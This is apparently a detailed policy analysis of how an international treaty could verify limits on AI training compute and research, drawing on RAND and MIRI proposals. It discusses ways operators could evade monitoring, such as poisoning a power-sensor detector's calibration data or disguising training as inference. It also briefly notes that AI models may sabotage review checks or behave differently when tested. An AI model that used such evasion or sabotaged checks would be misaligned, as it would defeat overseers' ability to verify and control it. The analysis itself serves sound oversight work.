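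To check a logged training run, inspectors use snapshots of the model that the developer saved during training. They choose a stretch between two snapshots at random, start from the first, and run the declared code on the declared data. If the log is accurate, the result should be close to the second snapshot. The sampling formula that nuclear inspectors use also applies here. If an operator has falsified 1% of the stretches, inspectors who re-run 230 of them have a 90% chance of catching at least one falsified stretch.

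Re-running has two limits. Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the American research organisation RAND, note that an operator might fake snapshots that pass the test without doing the declared training, so inspectors need further tests to detect them. Inspectors also can't detect an undeclared job by re-running a declared one, even if the log of the declared job is accurate.

To find missing jobs, inspectors need an independent estimate of how much work the chips did, for example from the electricity they used. Take a declared site with 100,000 H100s that run at 40% of their rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which is 989 trillion operations a second for each chip. In a 30-day month they perform

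100,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 10²⁶ FLOP

If the log accounts for 99% of that, about 10²⁴ FLOP a month is unaccounted for. The operator could use this compute to complete a training run forbidden by MIRI's draft every month, but would need about eight years to exceed a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP.

Baker and colleagues say that estimates made from outside the chip suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of computing going undeclared. They designed their system for work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. By the arithmetic above, 2,000 H100s perform about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in three months. A system that barely met RAND's aim could therefore miss a run several times larger than MIRI would allow.

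Network traffic is another source of evidence. Chips that train a model together have to exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust its weights, while chips that answer users' questions mostly send out text. A network tap, a device on the cables, could record a random sample of the traffic to compare with the log. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes such a device but offers only a schematic design. Baker and colleagues add that tapping the fastest links, which connect one AI chip to another, would require redesigning hardware that manufacturers build into the server or the chip package. The taps would also be useless if the traffic was encrypted and the operator kept the key.

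Inspectors could instead make large training runs impractical by limiting the connections between groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a group of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but only a slow connection to everything else. The slow link can carry text to users but not the data that a large training run would need to send between groups. Inspectors would check the cabling without having to read any code. These limits are attractive because the operator reveals little, but they depend on how developers train models today, and a training method that needed less communication would weaken them.

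The most detailed records would come from the AI chips. Secure boot, which lets a chip run only approved system software, could force the chip to sign a record of every job. Another feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on their data without showing it to each other. Nvidia sells chips with a version of it, and the UK AI Security Institute has piloted such technology with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

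Neither feature is secure enough yet to convince a rival government. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's comparable technologies. Software updates can fix some flaws, but fixing a hardware flaw usually requires replacing the chip. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### RAND's six layers

No single method here is reliable enough alone, so Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. They want each layer to deal with four kinds of failure: a declared job that is described falsely, a declared job that is described truthfully but breaks the rules, an unreported job on declared chips, and undeclared chips. To catch truthfully described jobs that break the rules, inspectors would test the declared model, data and code on secure machines. The table shows how the layers would handle the other three kinds.

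| Layer | False or unreported jobs | Undeclared chips | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | The chip signs a record of each job | The chip refuses to run forbidden jobs | Basic features on sale, versions secure against states only proposed |
| Network taps | Traffic has to match the log | Tamper-proof servers refuse forbidden jobs | Proposed |
| Power and other sensors | Re-run samples and compare total activity with the log | Inspectors trace chips from the factory | Sensors tested in laboratories, tracing partly in use for exports |
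| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report them | Staff report them | Deployable |
| Interviews | Staff contradict the log or each other | Builders and technicians give the site away | Deployable |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages | The same, with help from satellites | In use |

A violator will look for the weakest point. If inspectors had a 95% chance of finding an unreported job at a declared site but only a 30% chance of finding an undeclared site, a sensible violator would build an undeclared site, and the system's chance of detection would be 30%. Overlapping layers of verification help because two layers that each caught half of all violations would together catch three quarters, provided they failed independently.

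For undeclared chips, the three technical layers are less independent than they would seem from a count of six layers. Chips or servers that refuse forbidden jobs protect against a secret data centre only if every chip in it has the feature. To confirm that, inspectors would first have to find all the factories and older chips, as they would for tracing. Baker and colleagues accept that the overlap is only partial. If the original count of chips is wrong, all three technical layers are weaker, and the treaty depends on people and spies to find the secret site.

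Few of the technical tools are ready, but inspectors could start immediately with visits, serial numbers, cameras, sales records and satellite images. In 2024 *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that engineers could take less than two years to design and test one kind of monitoring processor, which owners would attach to existing chips. In 2025 Scher and colleagues expected it to take two to five years to develop on-chip security that would hold up against a government that feared getting caught. Until then, their draft relies on inspectors who stay at the site.

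### Chips that nobody registered

If a treaty were signed tomorrow, millions of chips would already be in use, and there would be no complete list of them. Even the low estimate of smuggled chips, 100,000 H100s, equals the number at the large site in the example above, which could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a month. The smuggled chips are probably scattered among many owners, but a government could collect them.

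Factories produce so many chips that the old stock will soon be a small fraction of the total, but Scher and colleagues point out that the number of unmonitored chips matters more than their share. If inspectors can keep new chips from escaping monitoring, that number will eventually fall, because AI chips usually stay in service for only a few years.

The proposed remedies are mostly ordinary police work and financial incentives. Governments could buy chips from their owners, offer cheap electricity to those who move them to monitored sites, and pay for broken ones so that nobody repairs them in secret. Undercover officers could pose as buyers or sellers. The cheapest remedy is to start registering chips before there is a treaty, while their owners have less reason to hide them.

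### Training spread over many sites

A hundred clusters of 16 H100s contain 1,600 chips. If communication between the clusters caused no delay, together they could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week, while a single cluster would need two years. In practice, slow connections would delay training considerably, but researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication. Such a network would also be harder to recognise. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), software that identifies training from power and network data becomes less accurate when a developer divides a run among several cloud providers.

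MIRI's draft tries to close this gap by treating chips as a single cluster if they share a building, have connections faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work on the same job over a network. It also limits the total memory of an unmonitored cluster, because spread-out training is easier on machines that can hold more of the model. And it would ban research into training methods designed to work outside monitored sites.

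The first of these rules is hard to enforce, because an inspector who cannot find a 16-chip cluster cannot check what it is connected to. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead of buildings. This is a better remedy, because someone who wants 1,600 chips has to buy them, however many rooms they end up in. A project with a hundred sites also needs more people to run it, and any of them might reveal it to others.

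### Training disguised as inference

An operator might hide training among the legitimate work of serving customers. The two are becoming harder to tell apart because developers now do some training by having a model write many answers and adjusting it towards the better ones. Most of the computing in such a run can be inference, the same kind of computing used to serve customers.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that power measurements identified training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but the operators were not trying to hide anything. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, summarises two 2026 experiments that did include deception. Gargiulo and Kulp identified training from a chip's electric current with 97% accuracy, and Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% using the chip's own activity readings. Against disguises that the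 software had not learned to recognise, detection fell as low as 48% in the first experiment and 43% in the second. Gargiulo and Kulp raised it back to at least 98% by adding a test for the moments when the model's weights change.

Kimpson built a detector that recognizes permitted work and flags everything else, so he did not have to predict disguises. He clamped a current sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded it while the chip was idle, while it answered requests (inference) and while it trained a model. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples of training, including training under five kinds of disguise. In a continuous test it caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds.

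That is an impressive result from a cheap sensor, but the test used only one chip and a tiny model, and the operator did not adapt the disguises to the detector. The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could ignore most of these, because a large training run should set off alarms on many chips at once, but someone would have to show that this works at a real data centre.

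The recordings of permitted work are the detector's weak spot. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the alarm went off almost constantly during idle periods, so an inspector would have noticed the mistake. When he mixed about 90 seconds of training into half an hour of the recordings that set the alarm's sensitivity, the detector missed every instance of one kind of hidden training, with no visible sign of a fault. Inspectors can test a detector by running some training themselves and checking whether the alarm sounds. This test exposed some of the faulty detectors, but not this one. It would be safer for inspectors to supervise the recordings, or to make their own on identical chips if the patterns carry over from one machine to another.

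Manufacturers might be able to design chips that cannot do large-scale training. Companies already sell chips specialised for inference, but MIRI's *Summary* of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a determined government might still train on them. Manufacturers would have to design new chips specifically to prevent this, and governments could still train on the millions of general-purpose chips already in use.

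### What inspectors would learn

A log of the jobs run on chips is far more sensitive than a register of the chips, which mostly reveals their locations. The evidence supporting the log includes a company's code, training data and model weights, and an inspector who could copy the weights would have the company's product.

Baker and colleagues propose a remedy similar to the neutral data centre of Harack and colleagues, except that the inspecting side would supply and guard the computers while the host controlled everything that left the room. For sensors and taps, the two sides would agree on simple, published designs, take random samples apart to look for hidden functions, and keep the devices off the internet. This should work for a device as simple as an electric current sensor, but proving that a modern computer chip contains nothing hidden is much harder.

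Armed forces and intelligence agencies may still refuse inspections. MIRI's draft allows lighter inspections at sensitive sites, with more automatic monitoring and fewer visits by foreigners. Scher and colleagues admit that other members might find this unfair. A member that wanted to cheat could also put a forbidden project at one of these sites. As a safeguard, if inspectors cannot verify what chips are used for, including because they are refused entry, the draft requires the chips to be switched off and an inspector or a trusted device to confirm that they stay off.

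## How quickly do better algorithms weaken a limit on compute?

If inspectors can reliably find only clusters of 1,000 or more chips, they can't enforce a training limit once forbidden training needs fewer. Algorithmic progress keeps lowering the number needed by letting developers reach the same capability with less compute. This progress includes better network designs, better training data and faster ways to do the same arithmetic.

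### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers usually pick a fixed level of performance and track how much compute developers need to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019 developers could match it with one forty-fourth of the compute, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. The estimate depends heavily on the level chosen, and *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that the pace could differ by a factor of about ten between an easy and a difficult target. Early models can reach an easy target just by using more compute, so less of the improvement is attributed to better algorithms.

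*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the compute a language model needs to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year. Barnett (2025) uses this estimate in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*.

A later estimate is twice as high. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, started from a practical problem. Models soon get nearly full marks on any one benchmark, or standard test, so no single test can track progress for long. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and put all the models and benchmarks on one scale, on which a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. They then related capability to training compute:

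*C* = *k* × ln(*F*) + *b*

Here *C* is a model's capability and *F* is its training compute in FLOP. The number *k* measures how much extra compute helps when the methods stay the same, and *b* measures the quality of the methods. They estimated *k* from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained several sizes in each generation with the same recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so each year the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of

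e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

This estimate is very uncertain. The first two Llama generations imply fivefold and fourfold gains, while Llama 3.1 implies a twentyfold gain, which Ho and colleagues distrust but cannot explain. Their full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. Since threefold is well within that range, the higher figure is not evidence that progress has sped up since 2024. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models that used the best methods of their time, rather than the most capable models, their central estimate was ninefold.

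These estimates exclude distilled models, which learn from the output of a stronger model, because the compute in the final run understates the total used to produce them. A violator would have no reason to avoid distillation, so where strong models are already on sale, the compute needed to copy one may fall faster than the estimates suggest.

The forum post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* proposes a far higher estimate of how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier model falls. A commenter objected that some of the earlier models, such as xAI's Grok 3, had probably used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so they were easy to match with less compute. The objection is fair, and it also means that a government threshold based on what an inefficient developer needed will become outdated especially fast.

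Newer figures measure training time rather than compute. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible on standard hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speed-up in 82 steps. Over two years, that would be nearly sixfold a year. But the model is tiny, and some of the steps probably made the chips work faster without reducing the number of operations.

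OpenAI's figures for its own models suggest that progress in pretraining has sped up sharply. Its *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives pretraining losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, so algorithms are not necessarily improving seven times faster. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that the loss fell faster because OpenAI, after struggling for two years to scale up pretraining, applied two years of research at once and started using the compute it had available. If so, the fast rate may not last, but it would still show that improvements can arrive in bursts, which an annual review of a threshold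 could miss.

Loss also doesn't reflect some algorithmic progress. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

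### How long a fixed threshold lasts

Suppose governments set a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP because a model trained with that much compute has a capability they consider dangerous. The table shows how much compute the same capability would need in later years, and how many H100s could supply it in 90 days. The chip counts are based on 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' rated speed, as in the earlier examples.

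| Years after signing | If needs fall threefold a year | If needs fall sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ FLOP, 13,000 chips | 10²⁶ FLOP, 13,000 chips |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 4,300 chips | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 2,200 chips |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 1,400 chips | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 360 chips |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 480 chips | 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, 60 chips |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 160 chips | 7.7 × 10²² FLOP, 10 chips |

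At $30,000 a chip, the hardware needed for a violation would cost about $390 million at signing. Three years later it would cost $14 million if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, or $1.8 million if they became six times as efficient. A small company could afford that. The cluster needed would fall below 1,000 chips, the size at which MIRI is unsure that outsiders could find it, after about 28 months at the slower rate and 17 months at the faster one.

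A threshold set exactly at the compute a capability needs stops covering that capability as soon as methods improve at all. A lower threshold lasts longer. If the capability needs *M* times as much compute as the threshold allows, and needs fall by a factor of *g* each year, the threshold covers it for

ln(*M*) / ln(*g*) years

A tenfold margin lasts about 25 months if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and 15 months if they become six times as efficient. MIRI's proposed ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP leaves a hundredfold margin below 10²⁶, which would last about 50 months at the slower rate and 31 months at the faster one. To keep the original margin, the treaty body would have to halve the threshold every seven and a half months at the slower rate, or every four and a half months at the faster one.

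These extrapolations are uncertain because estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. With no progress, the cap would last indefinitely. If algorithms improved fiftyfold a year, a single H100 could do the forbidden training in under ten days by the third year. The calculation also assumes that research continues at its current pace after governments sign an agreement.

A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would not have blocked most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, according to its December disclosure. Kaplan attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress, Radar Digital reports. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said some of these models used considerably less compute than that, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. Anthropic described 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point for regulation when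 it backed SB 53, a Californian AI law, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. Algorithmic progress would offset that tenfold reduction in 15 to 25 months, by the formula above.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) considers what the disclosure means for Plan A, a proposal to make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that inspectors monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier training needs less compute than people thought, inspectors will lose that coverage sooner. In a forum reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the word "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's strongest models used more compute. If Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10²⁶ FLOP to match it. Those numbers are guesses, but Nesov is right that the disclosure matters most if the models that used less compute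 are already dangerous.

If governments never adjust a limit, developers who obey it can also build stronger models each year. Ho and colleagues estimate that with constant compute, better methods would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, compared with 0.55 units a year for actual frontier models. A freeze on compute would therefore slow progress by a little under half. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are 0.56 units apart, so a developer at the cap could make a similar advance in just under two years. The estimates for constant compute range from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so the freeze might slow progress a great deal or hardly at all.

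### How much compute the research itself needs

Researchers need chips to test new training methods, so a limit on compute might also slow the research that weakens the limit. Barnett, of MIRI, investigated this by studying 36 innovations in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.

For each innovation, Barnett estimated the compute used to train every model in the original publication and added up the results. Some of the numbers came from the researchers themselves. Barnett also recorded the combined speed of the chips where the publication gave enough detail. The total for the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, including experiments that removed parts of the design to see whether they mattered. The team used one machine with eight chips, whose combined speed was less than a tenth of an H100's.

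None of the 36 innovations took more than 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half a percent of 10²⁶, so an ordinary cap on the size of training runs would have allowed all of this research. Barnett tested much stricter limits, either on the total operations a researcher may use over a period or on the number of chips a researcher may have. A limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would still have allowed about half of the innovations, and so would a limit of eight H100s. Scher considers a cluster of that size effectively undetectable.

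A limit on total operations and a limit on chips would stop different research. Developing nine of the innovations took almost no operations, because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics and could be checked without training a whole model. But some of them needed a lot of hardware. One method for dividing training among many chips used the equivalent of about 480 H100s, so a limit on chips would have blocked that work even though a limit on total operations would have allowed it.

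Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The same reasoning suggests that American export controls will do little to slow algorithmic research in rival countries, which probably already have enough chips for it. The data cover innovations from 2014 to 2024 and support this conclusion better for the past than for the future. All eight innovations from 2024 took more than 10²¹ FLOP, roughly the GPT-2 limit, and seven of them took more than 6 × 10²² FLOP.

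Another weakness of the result for eight H100s is that Barnett's appendix gives hardware figures for only 23 of the 36 innovations, and for none of the five that used the most operations. Eight H100s could still have done the largest of these projects, but would have taken about a year and a half at the speeds assumed above, so a hardware limit can delay research without preventing it.

Among innovations that used significant compute, the number of operations used grew 2.5-fold a year, and hardware capacity grew 2.1-fold. Computing performance per dollar rose only 1.3-fold a year, so falling prices explain only part of this growth. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will use about 1,000 H100s, and the median project that needs significant compute will use 10²⁴ FLOP. Barnett thinks that caps at those levels might slow algorithmic research. But researchers may be using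 more compute because they have more, rather than because their ideas require it.

Published papers also leave out much of the compute used in research, because they rarely count failed experiments, the earlier research they build on, or later tests on bigger models. Two of the most active speedrun volunteers told METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, that most of their time went into ideas that did not work, according to The Decoder. Barnett's sample also excludes methods that companies keep secret and all improvements to later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning. The published figures are therefore a lower bound on the compute researchers used. Researchers might have needed less than these figures, however, because with few chips they would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and look for ideas that take little compute to test.

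### Methods that pay off only at scale

The threshold calculation assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at every size of training run. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained models of different sizes using a modern Transformer, a "retro" Transformer without the improvements made since 2017, and an LSTM, the design that the Transformer replaced. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, one of the study's main findings is that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows as developers use more compute. Scher reads the study as showing that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on scale.

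*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text. The design might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

If many innovations work like this, a small cluster will catch up more slowly than the table suggests. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed to match a 10²⁶ FLOP run sixfold in the first year, but later methods help less because the run is now smaller. If the yearly gains are sixfold, fourfold and twofold, matching the original run after three years would take 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 270 chips running for 90 days. With a constant sixfold gain each year, it would take 60 chips. These gains are also made up, and Ho and colleagues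 say they had too little data to test how real gains vary with scale.

Scale also matters for developing new methods. Scher cites industry researchers who report that many ideas work in small experiments but disappoint in large ones. A secret team with eight H100s could produce plenty of ideas, but to learn which would work in a frontier model, it would need a larger cluster, which inspectors would be more likely to find. In one example from Barnett's list, researchers in 2022 corrected a mistaken rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. Their experiments took about 10²³ FLOP, a hundred times the GPT-2 limit.

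But only one team has to run the large experiments that show a method works. Once a large laboratory has done this and published the method, a secret project can use it without repeating the experiments. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would still let law-abiding laboratories run experiments far larger than any in Barnett's list. The need for large experiments therefore protects a cap much better if those laboratories keep their results secret or if an agreement also restricts their research.

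Better algorithms also help whoever has the most compute. A method that lets 500 chips train a model as good as last year's best lets 100,000 chips train a better one, and if the method works best at scale, the larger developer gains more from it. Under a cap, this should reassure a government that mainly fears falling behind. Compliant developers could use the same method in runs up to the cap, while a violator with a few hundred hidden chips would have much less compute. It is less reassuring if the danger is that someone will use a model to make a biological weapon, because a violator can do great harm with a model far behind the best.

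### Is compute the bottleneck in AI research?

If a lack of compute holds researchers back more than a lack of ideas or skilled labour, limiting their chips would slow algorithmic progress and keep a training cap effective for longer. Scher says that the extent of this bottleneck is "not publicly established" and that studies of automated AI research have reached different conclusions about how severe it is.

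Some evidence, including how much compute OpenAI used for experiments in 2024, suggests that compute matters a great deal. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that AI tools have made engineering work about 1.6 times as fast, but have sped up overall AI progress by only 1.15 to 1.2 times. This gap could be partly because engineers still have to wait for experiments to finish, but it could also be because other work, such as deciding which experiments to run, has not sped up as much.

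In the speedrun, by contrast, skilled labour seems to have been the main constraint, at least for small models. Volunteers improved training 33-fold on a task that takes minutes, and METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work. Nobody has shown that these methods work equally well for frontier models.

Past trends cannot show how much algorithmic progress depends on compute, because companies acquired more chips while also hiring more researchers and learning from earlier work. A better test would give similar teams different amounts of compute and compare the methods they find, including how well those methods work in large models. Barnett suggests interviewing researchers about how much compute they used for experiments they never published. Davidson thinks companies probably measure their own algorithmic progress every few months, which would give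 them more direct evidence, and he wants them to publish data that would show how that progress depends on scale.

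## Can research on better algorithms be restricted and checked?

If better methods weaken a limit on compute, governments could try to slow the research that produces them. Scher and colleagues include such restrictions in MIRI's draft agreement. They admit that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, but argue that a lasting halt needs it:

1. A model's capability depends on the compute that goes into training it and on the quality of the methods.
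2. If an agreement limits only compute or only methods, developers can keep making models more capable by improving the other.
3. The agreement has to keep AI below a dangerous level for a long time, possibly decades.
4. It therefore has to limit both.

Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods account for a little over half of the yearly gain in capability and extra compute for the rest, so limiting only one would let much of the progress continue. Barnett's study suggests that limiting compute would not stop most research on better methods.

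Whether an agreement needs to restrict research depends mostly on how long it is meant to last. During a six-month pause, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 1.7 at the threefold yearly rate, or 2.4 at the sixfold rate. Governments could allow for that by setting the compute limit 2.5 times lower at the start, without restricting research. A notice requirement doesn't need research restrictions either, because it isn't meant to limit capability. If better methods let important models fall below the reporting threshold, governments can lower it.

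A sudden discovery could undermine even a short pause. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of ordinary progress. A discovery of that size would use up most of a tenfold safety margin, and ordinary progress of threefold a year would use up the rest in less than four months. They also worry about approaches other than today's large neural networks, which might need much less compute. They expect that much more efficient methods exist, because current models learn from far more data than people do.

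Monitoring ever smaller clusters instead of restricting research might work for a while. Harack and colleagues expect rules on data-centre computing to be verifiable after a few years of serious effort, even if algorithms improve rapidly. But if past trends continued, a capability that takes 13,000 H100s for 90 days when an agreement is signed would take a single H100 after about nine years at the threefold rate, or five at the sixfold rate. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try. The case for restricting research is therefore weak for an agreement that lasts a year and much stronger for one that has to last decades.

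### What Article VIII would restrict

Article VIII of the draft lists four categories of restricted research:

- methods of training general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its capability or dramatically reduce the compute it needs
- methods of training across scattered sites, or of evading the compute limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

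Much of this list is meant to protect hardware monitoring. A new manufacturing process might let someone make chips outside the few factories that inspectors watch. A data centre with more efficient chips draws less power, so it is easier to hide.

The draft permits and encourages research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, as long as it does not advance general capabilities. A new international office, the Research Controls division, would classify restricted research as either prohibited or controlled. Controlled research may continue, but the host country's government must monitor it and let the division review it.

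Members may not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research, or supply chips for it. Scher and colleagues made this list long to cover projects that cross borders. For example, if a company in one country hired someone in a second to operate chips in a third, each of the three governments would be responsible for stopping its part.

The Research Controls division would also decide borderline cases, and researchers, companies and governments could ask it for a ruling. Each member would send a representative. The division could redefine the categories as technology changed. Its closest precedent is the American nuclear weapons agency, which makes everyday decisions about what counts as secret weapons information. Three hypothetical cases show how hard the job would be.

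Suppose an engineer finds a faster way to compute attention, the part of a Transformer that works out how the words in a text relate to one another. The same chips can now do 10% more training or serve 10% more customers. Serving existing models more cheaply is a permitted aim. A 10% gain in training is small, but twelve such gains multiply to a factor of 3.1 (1.1¹²), which is a typical year of algorithmic progress. A rule that prohibited only dramatic gains would miss progress made in small steps, while one that prohibited 10% gains would ban routine software engineering. The sensible ruling is probably to treat the method as controlled, and let the company use it to serve customers but not to train new models.

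In the second case, a hospital wants a model that finds tumours in scans, and its engineers devise a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. The tumour model is permitted, but the optimiser would quite possibly also train language models faster. The division could tell the hospital to use an older optimiser. If that doubled the compute needed for a training run of 10²¹ FLOP, the hospital would need only about 17 more hours on 16 H100s. The ruling would do real harm only if the tumour model did not work without the new optimiser.

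Finally, suppose several hospitals want to train a model together without pooling their patients' records. They would need a method for training across separate sites with little communication, as would a secret project spread over a hundred office buildings. The hospitals' purpose is harmless and specific, but the method could undermine the monitoring of chips, so Article VIII gives the division grounds to either permit or ban the hospitals' project.

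### Checking code, plans and publications

Scher lists 28 ways to check a research ban, some of which prevent violations rather than detect them. Eight would help find secret projects, including search warrants and sting operations. Twelve apply to declared organisations that could easily do prohibited research because of their staff or lawful work. Five check what declared chips are being used for. The last three are meant to stop dangerous models, algorithms and data from being developed or spreading. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to work best for finding secret projects, and automated checks to work best for monitoring declared organisations.

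Scher's first choice for checking declared organisations is automated code review. An AI model would read a company's code, experiment logs and research documents, and report to inspectors only whether it had found, for example, a new training algorithm. Companies already use similar tools to look for bugs. To trust the results, inspectors would have to know that the model was given all the code, that engineers could not trick it, and that it was not trying to sabotage the checks.

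False alarms could also be a problem. Suppose one in 10,000 code changes is prohibited, and the reviewing model catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The model would raise about 110 false alarms for every prohibited change it caught. Inspectors might have to read the code behind each alarm, and nearly all of it would be lawful and confidential.

A company could also hide some of its code from the reviewing model. Scher suggests a cryptographically signed record of all code, which would stop a company from changing old files unnoticed but would not reveal files it never entered. Hardware checks can help detect hidden code, because inspectors who re-run part of a declared training run can insist on using the version of the code that the model reviewed. If the results don't match, the company trained with something else.

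Declared organisations would also register their research plans before starting work. This would mainly prevent accidental violations, but it would also make violations harder to excuse. If prohibited work happened anyway, either the inspectors had misjudged the plan or someone had bypassed registration, which would itself be a violation. Ethics boards already approve medical studies this way, although slowly, and Scher thinks automation could make the process much faster.

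It is hard to predict from a plan where research will lead. The researchers who introduced the Transformer in 2017 tested it mainly on translation, so a reviewer might have approved it as work on a single application. Review before publication gives inspectors another chance to catch such work, once they can see the result. But it comes too late to prevent the discovery, and it would change how some computer scientists work, since they now write code in public repositories where anyone can read each change as they make it. The draft would have each government set up a secure way for researchers to report accidental discoveries, so that officials could try to contain them.

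### Checking data and the use of models

Developers can also improve a model by training it on better data, without changing the code. To check this, inspectors would first have to confirm which data the developer used. Researchers have proposed methods for this, but Scher thinks they are not yet ready for use. Inspectors would then need a rule to apply, such as a limit on the share of text written by other AI models. Scher also mentions capping computer code at 5% of the training data, with the aim of keeping new models from becoming good at AI research. Inspectors could measure compliance with a limit like that, but a general ban on "better data" would be much harder to apply because developers routinely clean and filter their data.

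If AI models do much of the research themselves, a prohibited project may consist largely of a model working through ideas and writing code. Inspectors would then want software that checks the model's requests, tool use and answers, and flags prohibited research. Many AI companies already screen their own models for forbidden uses. Scher expects that adding AI research to those uses would be fairly easy, but that proving to foreign inspectors that the software checks every request would be hard. Users might also disguise their requests, as they already do to get round other safeguards.

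Reading everything an AI model writes faces fewer legal and moral obstacles than monitoring people. But inference takes relatively few chips, so a team with a capable model could use it for research on a small unregistered cluster. Scher therefore says that inspectors would need to cover virtually all relevant clusters to be confident.

Chips could instead be designed to run only models on an approved list. Film and music companies have tried something similar to stop copying, with poor results. Someone would also have to show that each model on the list can't do prohibited research, and nobody can yet reliably establish the upper limit of a model's capabilities.

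Testing new models could at least reveal signs of a possible violation. If an agreement has frozen compute and research, a company's next model should not be much better than its last, so an unexplained improvement would justify a closer look. It would not prove a violation, because nobody can predict precisely how capable a model will be, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. These tests would also miss any project that keeps its models secret.

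### What a hidden laboratory could do with a discovery

A hidden laboratory with a few hundred chips might find a much better training method. It would want a large data centre to get the most out of the method, and inspectors would already be watching most of those. Scher therefore proposes that inspectors review the code of training runs at monitored sites and reject any runs that use new methods relevant to frontier AI. Under a strict version of this in MIRI's draft, medium-sized runs may use only methods from an approved list. A new method in a declared run would also be evidence that someone had done prohibited research.

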